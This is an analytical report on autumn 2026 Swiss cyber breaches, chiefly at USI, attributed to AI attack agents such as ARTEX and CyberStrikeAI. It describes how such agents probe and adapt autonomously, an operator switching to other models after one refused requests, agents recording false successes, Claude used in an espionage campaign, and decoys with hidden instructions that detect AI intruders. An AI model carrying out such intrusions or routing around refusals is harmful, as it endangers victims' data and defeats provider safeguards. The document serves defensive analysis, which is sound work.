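It may never become clear who has the data. In the interview of 20 November, Valnegri said that the forensic analysis was under way and that such operations leave traces. But he expected the traces to end at servers in places that he said guarantee anonymity, such as the Netherlands. The intruders' aim is also unclear, since the press accounts of the notice and the interview mention no ransom demand. They may have wanted this data in particular or taken whatever a vulnerable server held.

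### Where the accounts of the USI breach differ

laRegione's *Attacco hacker all'Università della Svizzera italiana* (2026) summarised the same notice as Corriere del Ticino, and the two newspapers agree on its contents. The accounts that followed are more definite about the theft than the notice was.

| | USI's notice, 19 November | Interview with Valnegri, 20 November | SRF's report, as relayed by Netzwoche, 2 December |
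|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Between 9 and 17 November | 9 and 17 November | Mid-November |
| What happened to the data | Unauthorised access | Theft | Theft, with all files accessed at the same time |
| People | Those whose data might be involved | 8,000 users notified | About 8,000 users whose data the attackers took |

The university's notice gives a period, while the interview gives two days for the thefts, 9 and 17 November. They could both be right if the intruders came on each of those days. But the two dates are in the reporter's words, not in a quotation from Valnegri, and the reporter may have shortened "between 9 and 17 November", so the university's wording is safer.

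Two short visits might have been enough to empty one server, whereas eight days of continuous access would also have left time to try to reach others. USI wrote that the breach concerned one of its applications and mentioned only one server. On 19 November, however, it was still investigating the extent of the breach, so it could not yet rule out that the intruders had gone further.

The figure of 8,000 first appeared as the number of people USI had warned. The university sent the warnings within days, while the forensic analysis was still in progress, so it probably wrote to everyone whose details were on the server, whether or not it could show that someone had copied them. According to Netzwoche's account of SRF's report, the attackers captured the data of 8,000 people.

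A journalist could easily have turned "notified" into "captured" by mistake. A more substantial explanation is that the number of people notified and the number affected may have been about the same. Valnegri told SRF that, according to the system logs, the attacker had accessed all the files simultaneously. If so, everyone with data on the server was affected.

About 8,000 people had data on a server that intruders entered, and the intruders probably took all of it. In its notice, USI reports only access, while both Corriere del Ticino and Netzwoche write of theft. A program can open every file on a server, for instance to search for passwords, without sending the contents anywhere, but an intruder who comes in over the internet and opens everything at once more likely intends to copy the files. USI has not published a number of confirmed thefts.

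The intruders at USI entered a server, probably stole data from it, and caused a minor disruption, perhaps by accident. There is no public sign that they gained wider privileges, and they may not have needed them, because the documents were on the vulnerable server.

### The other breached organisations

No source describes what the attackers did at the cantonal authority, the IT service provider or the small companies that came forward in November, so it is unclear whether these breaches caused the same harm as the one at USI.

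The harm could range from minor to severe. One cantonal office might have lost only the password to a public web page, while another might hold tax files or medical records. At an IT provider, the harm depends mostly on whether the attackers got from its own computers into its customers'. Reaching customers could have affected dozens of organisations; otherwise, the firm may have needed a few days to clean up.

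USI is also unlikely to be typical, because the case is public partly because of the harm. A university that has to warn 8,000 people can hardly keep a breach secret. Organisations have little reason to announce a break-in if the intruders found nothing of interest, so the public cases will tend to be those in which many people's data was at risk.

By the same reasoning, the silence of the others is only weak evidence that none of them had written to thousands of people by early December. An organisation may still be going through its logs, may have lost business documents that concern nobody outside it, or may have lost very sensitive files about a few dozen people and told them privately.

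## What did the AI agents do, and how is it known that they did it?

The NCSC has described how AI agents attack in general, but not what they did to any of the Swiss victims, and it has not published its evidence that agents took part. USI is the only victim that has publicly explained why it suspected an agent. Its reason is fairly weak, because an ordinary script could have left the same traces in its logs.

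### How the agents work

The agents described in the NCSC's notice of 24 November work in a loop. They search for a weakness, select a tool, and use the result, such as a refused login, to plan the next step. If a defence blocks an agent, the agent can switch to another known method, for instance from guessing passwords to looking for outdated software on the same server.

Microsoft analysed a break-in at an unnamed internet provider in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI, one of the two agents that the NCSC names as examples. Nothing connects the case to Switzerland, but it is one of the few with a published timeline. According to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), the operation found the login details for a database on the first server and was querying customer records within seven minutes of the first recorded command. By the thirteenth minute it had placed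 remote-control programs on three more servers. When direct connections to the outside failed, it rerouted them through another of the provider's machines. After a probe of a database service failed, the agent slightly changed two settings, including a waiting time that it raised from six seconds to eight, and tried again.

### Passwords and known flaws

The NCSC cites weaknesses such as standard or easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities in software or in systems connected to the internet. These are general examples, not findings about each victim, so they don't show that the breached cantonal authority, for instance, had left a factory password in place.

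Slightly more is public about the USI breach. Valnegri said that the attackers exploited a flaw in the software for online forms, but the press accounts don't name the product or report whether the flaw was already public. It may have been a known vulnerability that USI hadn't fixed yet, or a mistake in USI's own setup, such as a page that fails to check whether the visitor has logged in. Nobody publishes warnings about mistakes of the second kind, because each exists in only one place.

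The agent more likely used a known flaw or a faulty setup, but it could have discovered a new flaw in the product. Stefano Zanero, professor of computer security at the Politecnico di Milano, said in Corriere del Ticino's *Gli agenti IA?* (2026) that generative AI can find vulnerabilities in code and write programs to exploit them. But the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists mostly weak or leaked passwords, missing login checks and other common errors as the ways attackers got in with ARTEX, the other agent the NCSC gives as an example. The FBI also found that ARTEX is good at exploiting systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications. A server for job applications and surveys fits that description.

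There is no public information about the weaknesses at the cantonal authority, the IT service provider or the small companies.

### ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI

The NCSC did not say that the attackers in Switzerland used ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI, which both started as free tools for security testers.

A developer with the username "Autumn-27" released ARTEX in July 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to the FBI, the developer said it was for authorised tests within defined limits. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to another provider's model. They then describe a goal in ordinary language, and several agents work toward it.

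Criminals were using ARTEX by August. In one campaign, attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, an attack on customers of a ConnectWise backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 connected organisations, according to the version of the FBI's alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remain available. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,608 live ARTEX installations that anyone on the internet could reach in early November.

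A developer called "Ed1s0nZ" put the first CyberStrikeAI code on GitHub on 8 November 2025, according to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, assesses that the developer is based in China and has some ties to the Chinese government. The evidence for the ties is circumstantial. The developer shared the tool with a project of Knownsec, a security company that reportedly works for China's Ministry of State Security and army. The developer also listed an award from a state-run vulnerability database on a GitHub profile and later deleted the mention.

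In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used CyberStrikeAI to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. Rafati writes in *CyberStrikeAI* that weak passwords and exposed administration pages were enough to get in. Team Cymru connected the tool to these attacks through a single server, where its scans showed CyberStrikeAI running at an address Amazon had identified as the attacker's.

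ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September and discontinued the free version in November because of abuse. Independent copies are still online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The project's page had told users to run it only on systems they owned or had permission to test, but criminals evidently ignored this. The Hacker News also reports that the security company Kaspersky found attackers using CyberStrikeAI against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), Microsoft saw the same habits as in the internet provider case at seven other victims, two of them universities. An attack on a Swiss university is therefore not surprising, but none of this is evidence that USI's attackers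 used CyberStrikeAI.

Legitimate testers have good reasons to want such software. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS (not to be confused with ARTEX), came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. According to Red Hot Cyber, it found nine confirmed vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. Whenever a scan turned up something promising, ARTEMIS started another agent to investigate it while the search continued. The NCSC's count includes a lawful use of AI agents, the paid test in the Swiss postal sector.

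The attackers in Switzerland may also have used a tool that the Swiss notice does not name. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Canadian counterpart named five agentic offensive frameworks in a joint alert. Three of them, Cairn, PentAGI and HexStrike, are not in the Swiss notice. The attackers could also have used a modified copy of a framework or a private tool.

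### How much the agents did alone

The NCSC's phrase "with the assistance of an AI agent" leaves unclear how much of the work humans did, but the office also wrote that the use of agents "led to" the compromises. If that wording is precise, the agents contributed to the break-ins themselves, rather than only collecting background information, for example. Neither phrase shows whether a person chose the victims, approved each step or took over once the agent had found a way in.

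Speaking about AI agents in general, Zanero told Corriere del Ticino that agents can carry out attack attempts completely autonomously, though the intention to attack is human. He thinks skilled attackers currently get the best results by guiding the agent and giving it the attempts they would not have time for themselves. Without that guidance, he said, being attacked feels like facing dozens of hackers who are not very good and rather drunk. He gave no inside knowledge of the Swiss cases.

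Check Point's study of ARTEX is good evidence that the attempts can run on their own. The researchers could read both the operators' instructions and the agents' messages at ten installations whose owners had accidentally exposed their full databases. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) describes one campaign against cryptocurrency targets in which the operator set 292 objectives and then gave no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and produced 230 findings. Other operators mostly just checked progress or occasionally changed priorities.

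The cryptocurrency campaign earned its operator nothing. The agents sometimes recorded a theft as successful when a server had only sent a normal reply, and apparently nobody was checking. This fits Zanero's view that guidance still helps, although it is only one campaign.

A case described by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, fits it better. An attacker had an agent search for targets, obtain attack tools and start attacks without human intervention. The attacker also broke into systems by hand, and the confirmed impact came from this manual work. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* is about the same attacker, but its title leaves out the manual work.

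Microsoft was similarly cautious about the breach of the internet provider. Its report, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), describes the framework as "AI-assisted", and ThreatRoundup notes that Microsoft stopped short of calling the operation fully autonomous.

Skilled guidance probably matters less for the Swiss cases than for cryptocurrency theft, because getting into a system is enough to count as a success. Check Point's unsupervised agents got in by exploiting exposed databases and cloud passwords, even when they failed to make money from the access. An operator who only typed in a goal could therefore have caused all the Swiss break-ins, as could an expert who watched every step.

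If nobody selected the victims individually, the attackers may not have known or cared that some were critical infrastructure operators. Valnegri described the attack on USI in roughly these terms, telling Corriere del Ticino that such attacks used to come from people who wanted to harm a particular institution, but that AI agents now constantly search the network for vulnerabilities. He gave no evidence that this happened at USI, but it is plausible because Check Point found that most ARTEX campaigns were opportunistic.

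Six of SRF's ten cases, however, concerned cantonal authorities, although public administration normally sends only about a quarter of the mandatory reports. This is weak evidence that someone gave an agent a list of cantonal websites. But ten cases is a small sample, and cantonal authorities may have searched their records more thoroughly than others did once the NCSC shared its indicators.

### What USI's logs show

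Valnegri told SRF that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and exploited the flaw in the form software. According to Netzwoche, he inferred this from the simultaneous access to all the files.

The logs are good evidence of automation. Even if "simultaneously" only means within a few seconds, nobody could open the files of thousands of people that quickly by hand.

However, an ordinary script would leave the same trace. Once an intruder knows how to get at the files, downloading them is repetitive and requires almost no decisions. A short program can request many files in parallel, and a person could write one, or have a chatbot write it, in a few minutes. An agent would probably also use such a program, because sending every file through an AI model one at a time would be slow and expensive. If so, USI can't tell from the copying whether the attacker was a person or an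 agent.

Better evidence would come from earlier in the attack, when the intruder was looking for the flaw. The logs might show a series of failed requests, each sensibly adjusted in light of the previous error message. They might instead show the same fixed list of requests that thousands of other servers received that day, which would point to a script. USI has not said what its logs from that stage contain.

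The fault that alerted USI also doesn't show whether an agent carried out the attack. The FBI describes ARTEX as producing a lot of conspicuous traffic, so a clumsy attack that disrupts a service would be consistent with an agent, but it would be equally consistent with a badly written script.

Valnegri blamed AI agents on 20 November, while the forensic analysis was still under way. The outside specialists may have given him better evidence than he mentioned, or he may have reasoned from recent attacks elsewhere. Organisations have a mild interest in describing an attack as a new kind, as he did, because falling to a new kind of attack is less embarrassing than having overlooked an old flaw. Nothing indicates that he exaggerated, but his public statements alone don't establish that an agent took part.

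An agent probably took part. The main evidence is that the NCSC seems to have included USI among its cases. This is stronger evidence if the NCSC examined the technical data than if it relied on the university's description.

### Recognising an agent from the victim's side

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published on 5 December, lists signs by which victims can recognise such attacks ("Super Intelligence" here just means AI). The security company Tenable used a different criterion in *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. It counted the agents in one campaign as truly adaptive because they looked up attack techniques in public databases as they went along, while a script would have used a prepared set. A victim can't see these lookups, but may see attempts that fit an unusual system too well to have come from a prepared list.

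The table compares these signs with the one that USI reported.

| Sign in the victim's records | Could an ordinary script leave it? | Has USI reported it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to all files at once | Yes | Yes |
| Quick changes to failed requests | Yes, if its author foresaw the failure | No |
| Immediate use of newly found passwords | Yes, if its author built this in | No |
| Attempts that fit an unexpected reply | Hardly | No |
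| The tool's own name, such as "artex" | Only if someone copied the name | No |

Several of these signs could also come from a skilled person. *SoK*, a research review of decoy systems, sorts attackers into fixed scripts, AI agents and skilled humans (*SoK* (2025)). Scripts can't deal with the unexpected, and people need time to read and type, so the most convincing evidence of an agent is a long series of sensible reactions to unexpected replies, each within seconds. A single reaction proves little. For example, many ordinary programs wait longer after a failed connection, as happened in the internet provider case. Microsoft had better evidence in that case because it also tied the intrusion to a copy of CyberStrikeAI that the attackers were running.

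Researchers can identify agents fairly accurately under the right conditions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that release something valuable, such as a password, only if the visitor first does something that helps identify it. One decoy requires a written explanation for a change to a system. AI models phrase such explanations differently, so the defender can compare the text with samples from known models. The method identified the correct model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. In a separate test, it identified the software around the model from four candidates in 92% of runs.

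An ordinary victim could not easily repeat this. USI's form server was presumably not a decoy, so it would not have prompted the intruder for anything revealing. The accuracy figures also don't show how well the method can tell an AI agent from a person or a script, because every attacker in the experiments was an AI agent and the researchers only had to work out which one. Trace, an earlier method that Pasquini and colleagues review, has the same limitation. It identified the right family of models in 98% of sessions from the commands that agents ran on a decoy, but it was choosing among seven models and had no option for "a person" or "a script".

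Older decoys come closer to what USI would have needed. According to the same review, two research groups in 2024 used decoy systems with hidden instructions that an AI model might follow. A script would ignore them, so an intruder that follows them reveals that it is an AI model. Newer models are better at rejecting such instructions, and again the victim has to plant them before the attack.

Research on ordinary web traffic is only partly relevant. Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, compared seven AI browsing agents with human users on a test website. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished all seven from the humans, while a commercial detector from Cloudflare identified only one. But these agents were booking flights and shopping through a normal browser, and an attacking agent that sends its requests directly to a server leaves no mouse movements. *Whose Agent Are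 You?* (2026), another study of web agents, notes that an earlier detector could only tell bots from humans. USI's published evidence similarly supports the conclusion that a program was responsible, but not the narrower conclusion that the program was an AI agent.

The best evidence usually comes from the attacker's side. In a text republished by IT Voice, Check Point states that every AI operation in its report came to light through attackers' mistakes or AI providers' monitoring, and none through victims' defences. Check Point sells security products, so it has an interest in making detection sound difficult. Still, its ARTEX study relied on exposed databases, and Unit 42 identified the agent used by the attacker it studied from files accidentally left open. No similar discovery has been made public for the Swiss attacks.

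### What the NCSC may have had

The NCSC has not published the technical indicators that it shares with operators, or said whether they matched anything in the victims' records.

The FBI's public list gives an idea of what the traces could include. According to the FBI, ARTEX sometimes puts its own name into the label that a program sends when it contacts a website. It may also leave files with related or numbered names and create accounts within seconds. The list also contains many internet addresses that attackers have used. If the NCSC found several such traces at a victim, it would have much better evidence than simultaneous file access. It seems likely that it did in at least some of the cases, because it wrote specifically that the attackers had used agentic offensive frameworks. If it had known only about simultaneous file access, "automated attack" would have been the safer term.

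A match can still mislead, because attackers can change the label and, as the FBI warns, an address may later pass to somebody harmless. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles between June and late November and notes that some belong to researchers and professional testers rather than attackers. This matters most for the failed attacks in the December figures, some of which could have been scans by researchers that an operator found in its records and reported. A break-in followed by data theft, as at USI, is much harder to explain this way.

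### The attackers

The attackers are still unidentified, and neither the NCSC nor USI has named a suspect.

Identifying the tool would not help much in identifying the attacker. The FBI attributes ARTEX attacks to various actors, and anyone can download it. CyberStrikeAI's developer may have ties to the Chinese government, but the best-known attacker to use it was a Russian speaker. The choice of AI model is an equally poor clue. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common in the ARTEX installations that Check Point examined, apparently because they are cheap, capable and rarely refuse requests. In one case, the operator switched to Chinese models after an American one, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had blocked requests.

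A server's location is not much better as evidence of where an attacker comes from. Team Cymru's list places the server from the FortiGate attacks in Switzerland, but the attacker spoke Russian. Likewise, if USI's investigators trace the theft to a server in the Netherlands, which Valnegri gave as an example of where the trail might end, that won't show that the attacker is Dutch.

It is also unclear how many attackers there were. The cases became known within a few weeks of each other, which could mean a single campaign, and the operator with 292 objectives shows that one person could easily have attacked every Swiss victim. But separate attackers who downloaded the same popular tools in the autumn would have produced much the same pattern. The NCSC could test this by comparing addresses and file names across victims, and may already have done so.

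Investigators might learn more from the AI providers. If the attackers used a framework that sends its work to an outside company's model, as ARTEX can, that company may have a record of the goal they typed in and each step the agent took. Swiss prosecutors would have to identify the company and then get it to cooperate. If the attackers ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines, no provider would have such a record.

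## Do the cases show that the threat has changed?

The Swiss cases show that AI agents can break into Swiss organisations, but there are too few cases to show that attacks have become more frequent or more successful. Better evidence of a change comes from abroad and mostly concerns the speed and cost of attacks.

### The NCSC's claim

In its notice of 24 November, the NCSC wrote that the cases "represent a shift in the cyber threat landscape". It expects the growing use of AI agents to make attacks on organisations of every kind faster, more frequent and more successful.

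The NCSC had sounded calmer earlier in the year. In March 2026, it described the overall threat level for Switzerland as relatively stable. In August, the summary of its *Semi-Annual Report 2026/1* (2026) mentioned AI only as a way to make fraudulent messages more personal and credible.

Each part of the claim can be true without the others. Attacks can become faster without becoming more frequent, or much more frequent while a smaller share of them succeeds.

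### Speed

According to the NCSC, agents can often find and exploit a vulnerable system in a fraction of the time a person would take. They probably save most of that time between steps, because an agent decides what to do next in seconds, at any hour. Zanero told Corriere del Ticino that once inside, agents explore systems, gain privileges and start extracting data faster than a human could. If this happens at three in the morning, he said, the defenders may not have time to react.

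The internet provider case that Microsoft reported supports him, because the intruders were querying customer records within seven minutes. Nobody has published a comparable timeline for a Swiss victim. At USI, the first and last access were eight days apart. The only step known to be quick was opening the files, and an ordinary script could have done that just as fast.

AI can also shorten the time between the publication of a security fix and the first attack on people who don't have it yet. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. Firefox's developers had published security fixes but not yet delivered them to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

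The claim about speed is therefore well supported, though the Swiss cases add almost nothing to the evidence for it.

### Success

In November, Schütz said that four out of five attacks had succeeded, a rate of 80%. A few days later, the NCSC gave SRF a figure of three out of ten, or 30%. Both rates are based on so few cases that the true rate could be very different.

A standard way to express this is the exact 95% interval, which contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result. For four successes in five, the lower end is the rate *p* at which four or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

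5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.28

The upper end is the rate at which four or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.99

The true rate could therefore be from about 28% to 99%. The same calculation for three in ten gives about 7% to 65%. The intervals overlap a lot, so the fall from 80% to 30% is not good evidence that agents became less successful or that defences improved. Some cases probably also appear in both counts.

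Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because they are valid only if the reported attacks are a random sample of all attacks by AI agents. But victims are much more likely to notice a successful attack than a failed one, and the law requires operators to report only attacks that did some harm.

Suppose agents attack 1,000 Swiss organisations and get into 10 of them, a success rate of 1%. Five of the 10 victims report the break-in, but only one of the 990 organisations that kept the attackers out notices and reports the attempt. The NCSC then has six reports, five of them of successful attacks, so the success rate appears to be 83%. After the NCSC sends out technical indicators, operators search their records, and 11 more find and report a failed attempt. The apparent success rate drops to 29%, even though nothing about the attacks has changed. These two rates are close to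 the actual figures from November and December.

The figures can also be biased in the opposite direction, because an intruder who causes no fault and leaves quietly may never be counted. USI noticed its own intruders only because something broke.

People do report failed attempts that are easy to see. Before the reporting duty existed, the NCSC said that many of the cases reported to it were unsuccessful attempts, according to Swissinfo. But most of those cases were fraud, and anyone can recognise a clumsy fraudulent email, whereas a failed break-in may leave only a few lines in a server log that nobody reads.

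The NCSC's claim of a "higher success rate" also lacks a baseline. No one has published a Swiss success rate for attacks without agents, and the mandatory reports can't provide one because operators don't have to report failed attacks.

In its German notice, BACS used the word "Erfolgsquote", which means the share of attacks that succeed, though it may simply have meant that there will be more successful attacks. Agents could well lower the success rate. A skilled intruder who carefully picks 20 companies might get into four of them, or 20%. If the same person has an agent try 2,000 companies and it gets into 40, the success rate falls to 2%, but the number of victims, which matters more for Switzerland as a whole, rises tenfold.

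### Frequency

The NCSC had received twelve reports of AI-agent attacks on critical infrastructure by 6 December, all within about two and a half weeks. Mandatory reports have increased since the second half of 2025, when there were 145, so the twelve stand out less than a comparison with that period suggests. According to Inside IT's *Meldungen von Cybervorfällen beim Bund erreichen Rekordhoch* (2026), there were 280 mandatory reports from January to August 2026. Subtracting the 200 from the first half of the year leaves about 80 for July and August.

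| Period | Reports | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025, all mandatory reports | 145 | 5.5 |
| January to June 2026, all mandatory reports | 200 | 7.7 |
| July and August 2026, all mandatory reports | About 80 | About 9 |
| Mid-November to 6 December 2026, AI-agent attacks on operators | 12 | About 5 |

At the summer's pace, the NCSC would have received about 22 mandatory reports in two and a half weeks. The twelve reports are about half that number, but most concerned failed attempts, which operators don't normally report, and one concerned the paid test in the postal sector. The three hostile break-ins are a fairer comparison with the usual reports, and they equal about a seventh of the expected 22.

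The agent breaches stand out more when compared with similar attacks. According to Inside IT's *Cyber-Meldepflicht beschert dem Bacs Mehrarbeit* (2026), just under 26% of the mandatory reports in the first half of 2026 concerned unauthorised access. That is about two a week. The NCSC said most of these were email accounts that criminals had taken over through phishing. That leaves less than one other break-in a week, compared with three in two and a half weeks from agents alone.

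This is still weak evidence of an increase. The NCSC puts data leaks and ransomware in separate categories, though many of those cases also begin with a break-in. The attacks were spread over a longer period than the reports. The intruders first entered USI's server on 9 November, so the three break-ins may have taken place over a month or more.

### Additional attacks or new tools for old ones

If a criminal who used to guess passwords with a script now has ARTEX do it, the number of attacks stays the same. The NCSC would count an AI-agent case instead of an ordinary one. Agents increase the total only if they let people attack who previously couldn't, or let experienced attackers reach more victims.

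There are good reasons to expect both. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a warning from Cisco's security research team Talos, argues that such tools lower the skill an attacker needs and speed up intrusions. Zanero thinks that the number of potential attackers is growing, because people without the necessary skills can use freely available models, and that one agent can attack dozens or hundreds of companies at once.

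The Swiss totals can't confirm this yet because the latest published figures end in August, almost three months before the first AI-agent reports. The best test will be the NCSC's report on the second half of 2026, which will appear around the end of March 2027 if it follows last year's schedule. A sharp rise in the total from November onwards would suggest additional attacks, while a flat total with a growing share of AI-agent cases would suggest that agents were replacing older methods.

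Even a sharp rise would be hard to interpret, because reports were increasing anyway. From April to August 2026, operators sent 173 mandatory reports, up from 104 in the same months of 2025. Some of that increase probably reflects better compliance, since the duty was new in April 2025 and operators couldn't be fined until that October. But businesses also seem to be suffering more attacks. In a Deloitte survey of 281 board members, cited by Inside IT, 41% of companies had experienced a cyberattack, up 13 percentage points from three years earlier.

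Voluntary reports reached a record 1,587 in a single week in early October. They are even weaker evidence about agents, because most concerned phishing, attempted fraud and unwanted messages.

Another possible cause is the large number of newly published software flaws. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October, known as "Black October". These gave all attackers more flaws to exploit, whether or not they used an AI agent. AI may be partly responsible for this wave too, since models are good at finding flaws, but that is a different change from the one the NCSC described.

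Similar attacks may also have happened in Switzerland before these two cases without anyone recognising them. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice about ARTEX attacks since at least August on organisations around the world, in sectors including government, finance, energy and healthcare. It would be a little surprising if none had reached Switzerland before November. An operator attacked this way in September would probably have reported it as ordinary hacking, because the reporting form doesn't have to cover AI and few people knew what traces to look for.

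### The near-doubling of reachable agents

The NCSC's only figure for the growth of the threat is that the number of AI agents accessible over the internet, such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, had "almost doubled" since October. It did not publish the number, the starting date in October, or how it counted the agents.

BACS was probably counting installations, meaning servers on which somebody had set up one of the agent programs and left its control page open to the internet. The English wording could also mean that there were twice as many different programs to download, but the German is clearer. It describes the agents as "über das Internet erreichbar" (reachable over the internet), which is how specialists describe a running system that responds when contacted. BACS also took the figure as a sign that the tools were spreading, which makes more sense if it was counting copies in use.

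Counts like this vary enormously with the method, as the published ones show.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 21, by Team Cymru | Internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI, 20 January to 26 February 2026 |
| 2,557, by Check Point | Systems that had hosted ARTEX at any time up to early November |
| 1,608, by Check Point | ARTEX installations live and publicly accessible in early November |
| 8,427, cited by ThreatRoundup | Exposed ARTEX consoles found up to late November |

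In the last two rows, 1,608 is a snapshot of ARTEX installations, while 8,427 is a running total that includes installations that had already disappeared. More than a third of the systems in Check Point's larger count were no longer live, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that ARTEX spread fivefold within a few weeks. A running total can only grow, so it matters a lot whether the NCSC used one or a snapshot.

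The number of installations has almost certainly risen a great deal during 2026, because ARTEX didn't exist in the spring. It is plausible that the number doubled between October and late November, though this is harder to check. The FBI's warnings and the press coverage in those weeks would have made criminals and curious researchers want to try the software.

A doubling of installations doesn't mean that attacks doubled, although the subheading in Inside IT suggests it does. An installation may be used to attack nobody or to pursue 292 objectives, and some belong to authorised testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers found at least a tenth of more than 1,400 exposed installations alongside other malicious tools. The rest aren't necessarily harmless, so the criminal share is uncertain. Press coverage collected in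 the Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage* describes thousands of exposed installations but notes that the number of criminals using them is difficult to determine.

The count also misses careful attackers, who would hide their control page behind a password or a private network. If more attackers did this, the number of reachable agents could fall while attacks increased.

TechNadu's *CyberStrikeAI Deployed in Over 600 FortiGate Attacks Targeting 55 Countries* made a similar mistake earlier in the year when it attributed the firewall attacks of January and February to 21 internet addresses. Those were all the addresses on which Team Cymru saw CyberStrikeAI running, and it had linked only one of them to the attacks.

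### Earlier attacks with AI agents

By November 2026, attacks with AI agents were at least a year old. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that had used its model Claude to attack roughly thirty organisations around the world. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude's reports of what it had found sometimes included passwords that didn't work.

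Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing few technical details that others could check. But the company could see how the attackers used its model, so it knew about their failures as well as their successes. Its rough success rate is therefore more informative than the Swiss one, though it covers only one group of attackers and a model that is now more than a year old.

The group in Anthropic's report chose its targets and built its own software around Claude. A few months later, attackers could download such software for free, as those in the FortiGate campaign did. If any of the firewalls breached in that campaign was in Switzerland, the country's first attack with an AI agent came well before the ones the NCSC announced.

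The ARTEX campaigns since August continued this development, and the Swiss cases look like a small part of it. One of the unidentified attackers in Switzerland could be a state-backed group like the one in Anthropic's report, but nothing publicly known about the break-ins required such a group.

### Cheaper attacks and better free models

When Ticinonews asked him about the Swiss cases, Marco Carrera, a cybersecurity expert at Tinext, stressed that attacks now cost much less because agents can do work that used to take a team of skilled people. He compared an agent to a small hacker who doesn't eat, drink or sleep. Several agents divide up the work, he said, with one checking systems exposed to the internet, another looking for flaws and a third attacking.

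He gave no figures in the article, but other evidence supports him. Lee's $1,000 per working browser attack is cheap, since a specialist might need days or weeks for the same job. Simpler attacks, such as trying known passwords on thousands of servers, presumably cost much less. Attacking a small company can then become worthwhile.

The cost also depends on which AI model the attacker uses. Closed models run only on their developers' servers, where the developers can block misuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. This gives attackers a reason to use open-weight models, even though these are somewhat less capable.

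The gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity is fairly small. Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested slightly older open-weight models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so Epoch AI's longer lag does not mean that the gap has widened again.

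An attacker using a free model in October 2026 therefore had roughly the capabilities that the leading companies' models had offered in the spring. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI also found that open-weight models are much cheaper to run and warned that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

The exact lag may not matter much for the Swiss cases. If the agents got in with guessed passwords or known flaws, as the NCSC describes for such agents in general, a considerably older model might have been enough. The lag matters more for future attacks, because abilities that only the best closed model has today will probably be available to every ARTEX user by next summer.

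### How serious the experts think it is

Zanero compared the agents with dozens of not very good and rather drunk hackers, but he still considered them a threat because they are numerous, automatic and cheap, and many companies fall victim to trivial attacks. It is hard to defend against everything, so such agents may sooner or later find a way into a reasonably well-protected company.

The arithmetic supports his claim. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting into any one company, it will get into at least one of 100 companies about 63% of the time. Persistence helps less against a single target, because repeated attempts will fail if the server has no weakness that the agent can exploit.

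A test by a Danish security company shows the clumsiness. Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, ran ARTEX against his own company's website, with GLM-5.3 as its model. He had planted a false internet address that led back to the machine running ARTEX. ARTEX found the address, treated it as part of the target and started attacking itself. It also started looking at companies that merely resembled the target.

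The result suggests that some victims of these tools may be organisations the attacker never meant to attack. It does not show that ARTEX is harmless, since ARTEX was using the best open-weight model for cybersecurity and Joensen had prepared a trap for it.

Zanero was more worried about skilled attackers. He said the most sensitive infrastructure was already a target for motivated and competent people, who now have a tool that multiplies their efforts. The Swiss cases don't help assess this danger, because none of the known break-ins was at a utility.

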